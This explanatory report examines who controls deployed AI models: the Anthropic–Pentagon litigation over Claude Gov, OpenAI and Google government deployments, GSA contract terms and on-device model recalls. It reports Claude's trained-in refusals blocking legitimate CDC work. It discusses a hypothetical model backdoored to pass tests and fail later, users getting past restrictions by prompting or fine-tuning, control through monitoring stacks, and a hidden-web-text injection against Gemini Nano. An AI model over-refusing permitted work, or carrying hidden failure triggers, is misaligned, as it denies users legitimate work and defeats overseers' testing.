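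Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a Claude Gov model after delivering it, and it can't see the Pentagon's prompts, according to a declaration that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, gave to the federal court for the Northern District of California. Delivered models are static, so they can't change or degrade by themselves. Anthropic can't update them like ordinary software either. To change the model's behaviour, it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the replacement, which goes into use only if the Pentagon approves it.

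The usage policy can't technically block requests either. If the Pentagon had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, the policy would not have stopped the model from answering. Anthropic might never have found out, since the only automatic record would have been risk scores it couldn't read.

Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which had an interest in denying it had a kill switch. But the Pentagon tests the models and controls when they go into use, so it was well placed to contradict him, and it offered no evidence that he was wrong. It had been auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious software and didn't claim to have found any.

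The Pentagon changed its argument. In a declaration dated 17 March, Michael still warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

A meeting in December 2025 helps explain the Pentagon's original fear. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. In his memo, Michael described this as demanding an approval role in military decisions. No commander would want to wait for a company to answer the phone, but the call would only have been a contractual step, and Anthropic had no way to stop Claude Gov from operating without it.

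Relations got worse after the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion at length, media reports in the record said that Anthropic had raised concerns about its technology's role with Palantir, a Pentagon software contractor. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to this use of Claude, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to prevent it.

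Anthropic's most realistic way to stop Claude Gov would have been through a contractor. It could have accused Palantir of breaching the usage policy and threatened to end their agreement, forcing Palantir to choose between its supplier and the military. Amazon revoked access to Fable 5 at Anthropic's request in June, but in that case the US government was demanding the shutdown. A contractor would probably ignore such a request if the Pentagon wanted the model to keep running.

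### Two courts, two answers

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to models it had delivered, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. That left only the Pentagon's claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic, and this claim relied heavily on the company's public statements. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

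The Pentagon had also argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model by secretly training it to fail. Lin was unconvinced, because the Pentagon tests every model on the kinds of tasks it has planned for it and decides when to adopt a new one. She also pointed out that many suppliers could try to hide something in an update. The government's lawyers had written that Anthropic could alter a model in advance regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have posed the same risk if it had accepted the "any lawful use" term.

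A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. They found "ample support" for the view that using Claude posed a security risk. They relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. They also relied on the dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

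The lack of a kill switch made little difference to the majority. At the May hearing, Katsas had told Anthropic's lawyer that the Pentagon would need a new model within three months, and that it would be totally different from the current one, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The judges took the same view in their opinion, writing that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber" and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version.

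| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply chain act |
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Anthropic's power to stop a delivered model | None, and the Pentagon no longer claimed otherwise | Not decisive, because the Pentagon will need new models |
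| Anthropic's power to shape future models | No evidence that it would sabotage one, or that tests would miss it | A risk the law covers, whatever Anthropic's motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The rulings can coexist because they apply different laws. Lin read section 3252 as covering covert acts and hacks rather than open disagreement about a contract. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that narrower law, Bot Mutiny reports, but held that the 2018 act requires no bad motive. The test under that act "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges do disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and Lin's account seems more persuasive. A department worried only about a contract term could have stopped buying Claude, and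 Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

The evidence about refusals also seems weak. One of the incidents was probably at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which the government's lawyers mentioned repeatedly in the California case. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. We can infer little about Claude Gov from this incident, since Anthropic tailors that version to national security work. But the incident does show that trained-in restrictions can interfere with legitimate government work even when nobody at the company intends it.

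### The dissent and the petition for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the D.C. Circuit's ruling. She argued that "manipulate" in the 2018 act covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in a list with terms such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, it wouldn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its own restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

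That warning could apply to many companies, since the leading developers all train their models to refuse some requests. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, similarly argued that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

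The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side, takes the opposite view. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can endanger operations even if it has no intention of sabotage. That risk is a good reason for the military to avoid depending on a single supplier, but it is less clear why it requires a special designation. The D.C. Circuit answered that Claude was also in contractors' systems, and that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of investigating every use by every contractor.

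On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that he skipped the advance notice Congress required. The majority had held that any such mistake was harmless, because Anthropic could respond later and Hegseth rejected its arguments on 3 June.

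Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians have sided with Anthropic in urging the full court to take the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and argues that Congress had other threats in mind when it passed the law.

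The court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

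### Restrictions that come with the model

Anthropic couldn't stop a copy of Claude Gov after delivering it, but training had already influenced what the copy would do. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into a model are part of its weights, so every copy of the file includes them, even backups. They work without a key, a network connection or the holder's cooperation. A trained-in refusal takes effect as soon as someone enters the prompt, whereas an expiring licence might take weeks to stop a model on an air-gapped system.

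Some of these restrictions are specific, such as Claude's training not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Others are general. The D.C. Circuit describes how Anthropic trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles such as respecting privacy and political freedom. General principles could lead Claude to refuse requests that nobody at Anthropic had anticipated, which helps against new kinds of misuse but also makes refusals harder for a military customer to predict.

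However, a trained-in restriction is a poor substitute for an off switch. Anthropic has to choose the restriction before delivery. If it discovered a dangerous flaw a month later, it could offer the Pentagon a new model but couldn't make the Pentagon install it. The restriction also blocks certain tasks regardless of who is using the model. A copy of Claude can't detect that Anthropic has revoked the holder's licence or that a judge has ordered the holder to stop using it. It would still refuse to help make a nerve agent, but it would go on summarising intelligence reports.

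Holders can sometimes get around these restrictions with the right prompts, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Someone with full access to a model's weights could also fine-tune it to refuse less often. It is unclear whether the Pentagon or its contractors have enough access to Claude Gov to do this.

The poisoned model the government's lawyers described would be more like the Newag trains, which locked themselves without any signal from outside. Anthropic could in theory train a model to work normally in tests and fail under particular conditions. The Pentagon can't try every prompt, so it can't completely rule this out. But the same is true of any supplier's model, and there is no evidence that Anthropic has done it. Anthropic's known restrictions are different because it describes them openly and the Pentagon can look for unwanted refusals before approving a model.

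Anthropic could also refuse to supply new models, which would take effect slowly, like withholding data and parts for the F-35. The D.C. Circuit's remark about amber is about the Pentagon's dependence on new models. But Anthropic has much less leverage than the F-35's suppliers, because the Pentagon can switch to another company's models. Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other suppliers.

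If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, developers that want to sell to the Pentagon will have a reason to train fewer restrictions into their models. This would weaken the one form of control that still works on an isolated network. The Pentagon would presumably find an expiring licence even less acceptable, because it would let the developer stop a model during an operation. Michael wrongly thought Anthropic already had that power.

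### How quickly the agencies stopped

The holders, by contrast, could stop using Claude at any time. On 27 February, the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, announced that it was immediately suspending all Anthropic models on its USAi platform. The same day, the Office of Personnel Management told staff it had blocked access to Claude. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March, and leaders at the Department of Homeland Security ordered a firewall block on Anthropic's tools.

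These dates come from the Northern District of California, and most show when an agency gave an instruction, not when the last person stopped using Claude. The Treasury's records also indicate when access ended. It announced on Monday 2 March that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products, and the models were no longer available on its systems by the end of that week.

Many of the civilian agencies probably had no copy of the weights to shut down. If they were using a service hosted by someone else, they could stop using Claude by blocking a web address or removing it from a menu, and they could easily reverse the decision when Judge Lin suspended Trump's order four weeks later.

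The Pentagon gave itself much longer. According to Bot Mutiny, staff had 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products, although the order also said to do so "as soon as practical". The Pentagon probably needed most of that time to replace Claude in its own work and in its contractors' products, since whoever runs the servers could turn the model off in minutes. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". A holder that depends heavily on a model may therefore be slow to turn it off even when it has complete control of the machines.

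The long phase-out also fits badly with the Pentagon's claim that the danger was too urgent to give Anthropic advance notice. If officials had expected Anthropic to sabotage a military operation, they would probably not have let their staff keep using Claude for up to six months.

Judge Lin suspended one of the two designations only three weeks after the removal order, and it is unclear how much the Pentagon had removed by then. In April, news reports indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The government's lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts hadn't yet been terminated. If the Pentagon does delete its copies of Claude Gov, Anthropic won't be able to verify the deletion, because it can't look inside the systems where they run.

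## How other government deployments divide control

The Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI within hours of banning Claude. According to OpenAI, the agreement gives OpenAI more control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI has also put a model on a nuclear weapons laboratory's own supercomputer, where OpenAI probably has no control over it. Google will install Gemini in a government's building only if Google operates the installation.

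### OpenAI's safety stack at the Pentagon

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes "a cloud-only deployment, with a safety stack that we run". OpenAI keeps full discretion over this stack, the set of filters and monitors around the model, including the right to update the classifiers that check for prohibited uses. It also sends security-cleared engineers to work with the government. It won't supply models without safety training or install any model on edge devices, which are machines in the field such as drones.

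A developer that runs the filters can probably stop the model too, because a filter that blocks some requests could block all of them. But OpenAI describes its classifiers as a way to verify that nobody crosses its red lines, so they may only flag requests. Claude Gov's monitoring software couldn't block anything. The only way OpenAI mentions to stop the model is to terminate the contract if the Pentagon violates it.

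The term "cloud-only" also leaves open who controls the machines. Classified clouds are data centres that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run for the government, separate from the public internet. OpenAI's statement doesn't name its host. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted at the time that OpenAI was not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses. The company hosting the model could halt inference. To change a filter, OpenAI would probably need its cleared staff inside the classified network, or someone there willing to install the update. If the Pentagon withdrew the staff's access, OpenAI could lose much of its control without any change to the software.

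The contract language that OpenAI published covers how the Pentagon may use the system, but not where it runs or who controls the safety stack, so the public has only OpenAI's word on those two points. It lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", much like the term Anthropic refused. If a classifier blocked a lawful request, the Pentagon could complain of a breach, and OpenAI could reply that it has the right to set its own filters. The D.C. Circuit treated Claude's trained-in refusals as a security risk. By that reasoning, filters that OpenAI can change during an operation would be a greater risk. The Pentagon accepted them anyway, which makes it harder to believe that technical control was its main worry about Anthropic.

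OpenAI's right to terminate might also be hard to use. OpenAI believes the contract holds the Pentagon to today's surveillance and weapons rules even if those rules later change. But the published text mostly refers to "applicable law" and to whatever "Department policy requires". If the Pentagon relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons, the two sides might disagree about whether it had broken the contract.

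### A model on the Los Alamos supercomputer

OpenAI gave up more control at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. In January 2025, the laboratory announced a partnership to "install" OpenAI's models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* adds that Microsoft would help with the deployment, and that researchers from two other laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share the model. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network, and Venado was running OpenAI's o3 by August, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025).

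The laboratory can stop this copy at any time, since it runs the computer. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency in charge of the three laboratories, could presumably order it to do so. OpenAI has not described a way to stop the model remotely. It could have delivered encrypted weights with an expiring licence, but a weapons laboratory would have little reason to accept one. If OpenAI found a flaw in o3, it could warn the laboratory and offer a replacement.

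Updates also have to go through the laboratory. The January announcement was for o1 or another model in the same series, but the laboratory launched with the newer o3, so there was evidently a way to bring in a later model. Someone has to carry the new file onto a classified network by hand, and the laboratory decides whether to load it. If it declined, the old copy would keep working, even after OpenAI had retired o3 everywhere else.

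### Gemini in a sealed installation

Google offers Gemini on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which it said in April 2025 had been authorised for US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels. Google's operators could stop Gemini manually, but only while the customer let them into the building. If Google ordered a shutdown that the customer opposed, guards could keep the operators out.

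The operators also have to bring in each new version of Gemini. An update needs the consent of both Google and the customer.

| | OpenAI at the Pentagon | OpenAI at Los Alamos | Gemini on air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the copy sits | A classified cloud | The laboratory's supercomputer | A Google-operated installation in the customer's building |
| Who can halt inference | The cloud host and the Pentagon; probably OpenAI, if its filters can block requests | The laboratory | Google's operators while they have access, and the customer |
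| How an update enters | OpenAI updates its own filters, probably through cleared staff | Someone carries in a new model and the laboratory loads it | Operators bring it in with the customer's permission |
| What could remove the developer's control | Loss of access for cleared staff | It probably has none to lose | Exclusion from the building |

### The General Services Administration's contract clause

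In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) tried to settle some of these questions in a standard contract clause. It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March, a week after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The draft gave the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract.

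The March draft also barred a system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but it didn't require the vendor to retrain the model or change its weights. It would apparently have allowed the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, but not a separate vendor filter that blocked lawful requests. A vendor with a safety stack like the one OpenAI describes for its Pentagon deployment might have had to switch off part of it.

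The government could suspend a system until the vendor fixed its performance problems, but the vendor had no right to suspend it. The government would own any version fine-tuned for it under the contract, although the vendor kept the base model. When the contract ended, the vendor had to delete the fine-tuned version from its own systems and certify the deletion. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which the customer certifies deletion to the developer.

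After industry objected, GSA published a narrower draft on 17 June. The licence was still irrevocable, but Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes new wording that limits it to "the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract. Vendors also wouldn't have to disclose their weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

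Lawyers disagree about whether the June draft kept the ban on policy-based refusals. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list the ban among the unchanged provisions. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, write that GSA removed it. Venable's summary of the June licence doesn't mention the ban, which fits the second reading better but doesn't prove it.

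GSA has adopted a clause, but not yet as a formal regulation. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, a policy that departs from its existing rules and can take effect before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. The government can now suspend a model "at any time", without citing a performance problem. Will describes many changes since June but none to the licence, so the licence is probably still irrevocable. The clause overrides any conflicting vendor terms, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

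An irrevocable licence takes away the developer's legal right to end the government's use, but not any technical power to do so. A developer that hosts its own model could still switch it off and dispute the contract afterwards. Letson and colleagues explain that the June draft required 30 days' notice before a vendor discontinued a model, but allowed immediate notice for emergency changes. A vendor that withdrew a model within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, would have to argue that the withdrawal was an emergency change.

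The June draft let the government test the replacement model during those 30 days. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private companies ask for something similar. A buyer with a tested replacement has less to fear from a shutdown, so the developer may also find it easier to carry one out.

Under the June draft, contractors were also to favour models from American companies under American law and avoid models whose core components an adversary government could control. Other governments have similar worries about American companies.

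### The court's email and the refinery's

Two disputes over Microsoft's office services in 2025 turned this worry into policy in several countries. Neither involved an AI model.

In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC), which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions barred American companies from providing services to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

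Many people concluded that Microsoft had cut off the court, but Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself, and had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both could be true of the events, since Khan could have lost his account while everyone else at the court kept theirs. It is unclear from Microsoft's statement whether Microsoft's staff or the court's disabled the account. Later that year, the ICC confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source alternative from a company owned by the German government.

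Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and four days later the whole company lost access to Microsoft's email and Teams services. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, saying Microsoft had locked it out of its own data and of software it had fully paid for. It argued that Microsoft had acted without notice, based on Microsoft's own reading of the sanctions. Microsoft restored the services within days and said it was talking to the EU about keeping them running. Nayara then dropped the case.

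Nayara, an Indian company that had broken no Indian or American law, lost service because of a European measure. A government that buys software from abroad therefore has to consider every country where the vendor does business, not just the vendor's home country.

### Microsoft's promises and models that run locally

Microsoft had already tried to reassure European customers. In April 2025, its president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would go to court to contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. Microsoft offered to write this promise into its contracts with European governments and the European Commission. It also promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to arrange for European partners to keep services running if it ever had to stop.

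The promise to sue has some value because a court might suspend an unlawful order. But Microsoft would normally have to obey the order unless a judge intervened, and Anthropic took Fable 5 down the same evening it received its order. The backup code might be more useful over time, but the partners would still need data centres, engineers and recent copies of customers' data.

Other buyers want systems that need no outside service. In February 2026, Microsoft announced that customers of its "sovereign" cloud could run large AI models on their own hardware while completely disconnected. In January, the French armed forces ministry had announced an agreement with Mistral AI to use its models on French infrastructure. Buying from a French developer also avoids a foreign vendor, but not every foreign supplier, because most of the chips that run these models are American designs.

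### The argument against any outside switch

Governments that insist on local control tend to conclude from these cases that no outside party may have a way to switch off public systems that can't tolerate a sudden interruption. They reason that a foreign vendor, or a state with power over it, may cut off the service.

The evidence for the claim about foreign pressure is good. The American order against Fable 5 is the closest precedent, because it concerned an AI model and was aimed specifically at foreign nationals. Allies that bought the F-35 worry about losing American data and parts for the same reason. A vendor's good intentions do little to reduce this risk, since Anthropic disagreed with the order and complied anyway.

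Whether a system can tolerate an interruption depends on what it does and how well its owner has prepared. Khan moved to another email provider. A tax office that uses a model to draft letters could have its staff write them, or switch to another model it had already tested. An air force that relied on a model to sort incoming missile tracks might not have time to do either. The argument works only for systems that can't be offline while a replacement is found, though governments often describe all their systems as critical.

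The conclusion is stronger than these two claims support. They show that no foreign company or state should be able to stop a critical system suddenly and by itself. They don't rule out a switch that works slowly, one that needs a domestic body's agreement, or one the customer controls. Removing the switch also doesn't make a government independent, because it may still need foreign chips, security fixes and newer models, all of which a supplier can withhold without interfering with the installed copy.

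### What a government loses without one

A developer that can't switch off a government's copy of its model can't stop the government from misusing it. A police force could use its copy to track journalists, and the developer might never find out. Defenders of sovereignty can fairly answer that a country's own courts and parliament should supervise its police, and that an American company has no mandate to do so. That argument is persuasive where the courts are independent. Where they aren't, the developer's refusal might be the only restraint left, but the governments most likely to misuse a model are also the least likely to accept an outside switch.

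A government with a sealed installation also gives up the developer's ability to recall a faulty model. Suppose a developer discovers that a model sometimes gives dangerously wrong drug doses when a prompt mentions a rare condition. It can correct its own service the same day, but it can only warn the customer with the sealed installation, who then has to notice the warning, believe it and act. A health ministry has a strong reason to act, because its own patients are at risk. It is less likely to act if the flaw endangers people elsewhere, for example by helping the ministry's users break into foreign computer systems.

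The simplest compromise is to let the customer shut off the model and require the developer to report problems quickly. GSA's clause works roughly like this. It gives vendors seven days to report any change that materially weakens a model's safeguards, and it lets the government suspend the model. This protects against malfunction if the customer is attentive, but not against deliberate misuse by the customer.

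A government could also accept a foreign off switch that works slowly. If the developer renewed a 90-day licence every week, the customer would have at least 83 days to find a replacement after renewals stopped. A foreign state could no longer cause a sudden outage, but the developer would need up to 90 days to stop a dangerous copy.

When only the developer and the customer share control of the switch, one of them can always override the other. If either can stop the model, a foreign developer can still shut it off against the customer's wishes. If both must agree, the customer can veto any attempt to stop its own misuse.

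Adding a domestic regulator solves part of this problem. Suppose a health ministry's licence expires every week, and renewing it takes signatures from any two of the developer, the ministry and the regulator. If the US government orders the developer to stop signing, the ministry and the regulator can still renew the licence. If the ministry misuses the model, the developer and the regulator can both refuse to sign, and the model will stop within a week.

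This arrangement depends on the regulator's willingness to defy the ministry. If both answer to the same minister, they will probably sign together, and the developer's signature will make no difference. The ministry would also have the machines in its own building, so the lock would have to withstand an owner with plenty of time and money. Still, a government that refuses all outside control could accept this arrangement, because no foreign party could stop its model unilaterally.

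## Models on phones and personal computers

Governments can negotiate over who may switch off their copy of a model, but people who buy a phone or laptop with a model on it rarely can, because the company behind the operating system or browser can usually replace the model without asking them. Apple or Google therefore has more control over a copy on someone's phone than Anthropic has over one at the Pentagon. But a change can take weeks or months to reach most devices, and some never receive it.

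### How the models arrive and change

Apple's on-device model powers much of Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features. The model changed when people updated to versions 26.4 and 27 of Apple's operating systems, according to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*. Apple's executives have also said the company frequently updates its models over the air, AppleInsider reports, so some changes may not need a new operating system.

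On Android phones, a system service called AICore downloads and updates Gemini Nano, Google's small on-device model. The apps that use Gemini Nano don't handle these downloads. Google's *About Android AICore* explains that the phone keeps the old version for up to three days after an update so it can switch back if the new one fails.

Google's Chrome browser also uses Gemini Nano. Chrome normally downloads the model when a website first calls one of the browser's AI features, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). It tests the computer's graphics chip to choose a version, such as one with two or four billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. Chrome checks for a new version each time it starts, downloads the whole file in the background and switches to it without a restart. It deletes the model if the disk is nearly full or if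 a company's administrators disable the feature.

Microsoft puts a small language model, Phi Silica, on Copilot+ PCs, which are Windows computers with a dedicated AI chip. Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes how Windows Update delivers new versions separately from the main Windows features. Microsoft released updates to Phi Silica on 25 April, 28 May and 26 June 2025.

In all these cases, the model's developer also controls the update channel. A developer without its own operating system or browser would need another company's help to replace its model. If Mistral supplied a small model for a note-taking app, for example, the app's maker would decide when to replace it. Mistral would have to ask for the change, much as Anthropic had to ask Amazon to take down Fable 5.

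| Model | Who controls the channel | When a new version takes over | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | Apple | Usually when the owner updates the operating system | The owner puts off the update |
| Gemini Nano on Android | Google, through AICore | After a background download | The phone is offline, or goes back to the old version |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | Google, through the browser | As soon as the download finishes | The browser stays closed, or stays open without restarting |
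| Phi Silica | Microsoft, through Windows Update | After an automatic installation | The computer lacks the latest Windows update |
| A model inside an app | The app's maker | When the app or its model file updates | The owner doesn't update the app |

### A recall, step by step

Suppose Google discovered that hidden text on a web page could make Gemini Nano describe a scam as safe. A recall in Chrome would probably go like this:

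1. Google decides which versions to withdraw, including the variants for weaker computers. It stops offering the old files for download, because a computer that deleted one could otherwise fetch it again.
2. Google prepares a repaired model, or an update that turns the affected features off. It signs the update digitally so that Chrome can confirm where it came from.
3. Each computer finds the update the next time it is online and Chrome starts. Someone who leaves the browser open for two weeks might keep the old model for two weeks.
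4. Chrome downloads the new model and switches to it. A change that came with a new version of macOS or iOS would also need the device to restart.
5. Google checks how many computers still have the old version.

Outsiders would find the last step difficult. In a discussion started by Ellis (2025), a member of the Chrome team said that users don't know when an update has happened, and that Chrome deliberately hides the model's version from websites. A user can look up the version on an internal Chrome page, but a regulator tracking the recall would probably have to rely on Google's own count.

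Google lists several reasons Chrome may delete a model, but a direct command from Google isn't one of them. This may not matter much, since replacing the model with a harmless one would have nearly the same effect. On Android, Google would also have to prevent phones from going back to the old version, which they keep for three days.

Apple may have accidentally shown that a company's servers can disable models that run locally. On 19 June 2025, many people's devices got stuck trying to update Apple Intelligence, and its on-device tools disappeared. An AppleInsider writer had used Apple's writing tools several times after 1pm, then lost them on every device except a Mac mini. The features began to return around 10pm Eastern time. AppleInsider suspected a faulty change on Apple's servers, and thought the problem might have affected only devices running test versions of the operating systems.

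### How many devices would still run the old model?

The companies' guides explain when devices check for updates, but not how many devices have installed one after a week or a month. The following figures are therefore illustrations based on assumed installation speeds, not estimates for any real product.

Suppose 100 million devices have a model that its developer wants to replace, and 5 million of them will never take the update. Among the other 95 million, half of those that still have the old model replace it every *h* days. After *t* days, the number of devices still running the old model, in millions, is:

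5 + 95 × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

If devices update in the background, *h* might be 3 days. If each owner has to install a new operating system, *h* might be 30 days.

| Time since the recall | Background update (h = 3) | Operating-system update (h = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 24 million | 86 million |
| 30 days | 5 million | 53 million |
| 90 days | 5 million | 17 million |

Within a month, background updates bring the new model to almost every device the developer can reach, and a faster channel would not help with the remaining 5 million. With operating-system updates, 17 million devices still have the old model after 90 days, about 12 million of them because their owners haven't updated yet. A developer that wants to recall models quickly should therefore be able to update them separately from the operating system, as Google and Microsoft do.

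Companies also deliberately delay their own updates. Microsoft often releases a change to some computers first, in case it breaks something. According to Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one*, Microsoft first let people remove one Windows image model in a preview update on 28 July 2026, then included the change in the general update on 11 August. Microsoft could skip the two-week wait in an emergency, but a faulty update would then reach every computer at once.

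### Devices and files that escape

A phone without a connection can't receive a recall, and its model still works. Google advertises offline use as a benefit of AICore, whose features run in airplane mode. None of these companies describes an expiring licence that would stop the model after a long time offline.

Other devices are online but no longer get updates. Microsoft stopped supporting the Home and Pro editions of Windows 11 version 24H2 on 13 October 2026. It requires the latest general Windows update before it installs a new version of Phi Silica, so a computer that stays on 24H2 may keep its existing model indefinitely. Apple evidently expects people to keep old models too. Its *Updating prompts for new model versions* tells app makers to write separate instructions for each model version if necessary, so that their apps work for everyone.

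The operating system's model updates do not cover models that apps include themselves. Since June 2026, Apple has let app makers use other companies' on-device models through the same programming tools as its own. If one of these models had a dangerous flaw, updating Apple's model would not fix it. Someone would have to identify every app that contained the flawed model and get each maker to release an update.

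A user can copy Gemini Nano's weights, which Chrome stores in an ordinary folder in a file called weights.bin. Anyone who saved this file to another drive would still have it after Chrome deleted the original, and an update to Chrome would not change the copy.

### Forced replacements so far

There seems to be no public case of a company recalling an on-device model because it was dangerous. But companies often replace these models for ordinary reasons, and customised versions that others have built can then stop working. Apple used to let app makers train adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise its model for a task. Each adapter worked only with certain versions of the operating system, so Apple told app makers to train a new one for each version of its toolkit.

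In the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* on Apple's developer forum, an app maker asked when the tools for version 27 would arrive and was told that Apple no longer supported adapters as of that version. An app that depended on an adapter would therefore have to work without it on any device updated to that version. The app's maker could not keep the old base model either, because app makers don't control which model is on the phone.

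### Users who want the model gone

Many recent complaints are about models that the company reinstalls after users delete them. In 2009, by contrast, Kindle owners objected when Amazon deleted books they wanted to keep. In October 2025, vvanglro hulk complained in *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* of turning off every related setting in Chrome and deleting the model, after which it returned. The reply was that this could not be prevented if a website called one of the AI features.

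The complaint reached a wider audience on 4 May 2026, when privacy researcher Alexander Hanff published an investigation of Chrome's downloads. He estimated that Chrome had put the 4 GB file on hundreds of millions of devices without asking for consent, and argued that this broke European privacy law (PPC Land, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that when users deleted the file, Chrome treated the deletion as a temporary error and downloaded the file again.

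Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024 and that the model powers security features such as scam detection. In a statement to 9to5Google that Sarkariforms reposted, Google added that in February it had begun introducing a setting to remove the model, and that Chrome would stop downloading and updating the model once a user turned it off. In August, Google disclosed that Chrome needs about 20 GB of free space to download the model (Kerns, 2026, *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI*).

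Apple has made it harder for Mac users to remove its AI models. In August, UW–Madison's *Enabling or Disabling Apple Intelligence* (2026) told the university's staff and students that turning off Apple Intelligence removed its models. *RemoveMacAI turns off Apple Intelligence on macOS 27 and deletes its models* (Zorz, 2026) reports that macOS 27 has no such switch and that the models stay on the disk even after a user disables the features. RemoveMacAI, a free tool by an independent developer, deletes about 12 GB of models and redirects any new download so that it fails.

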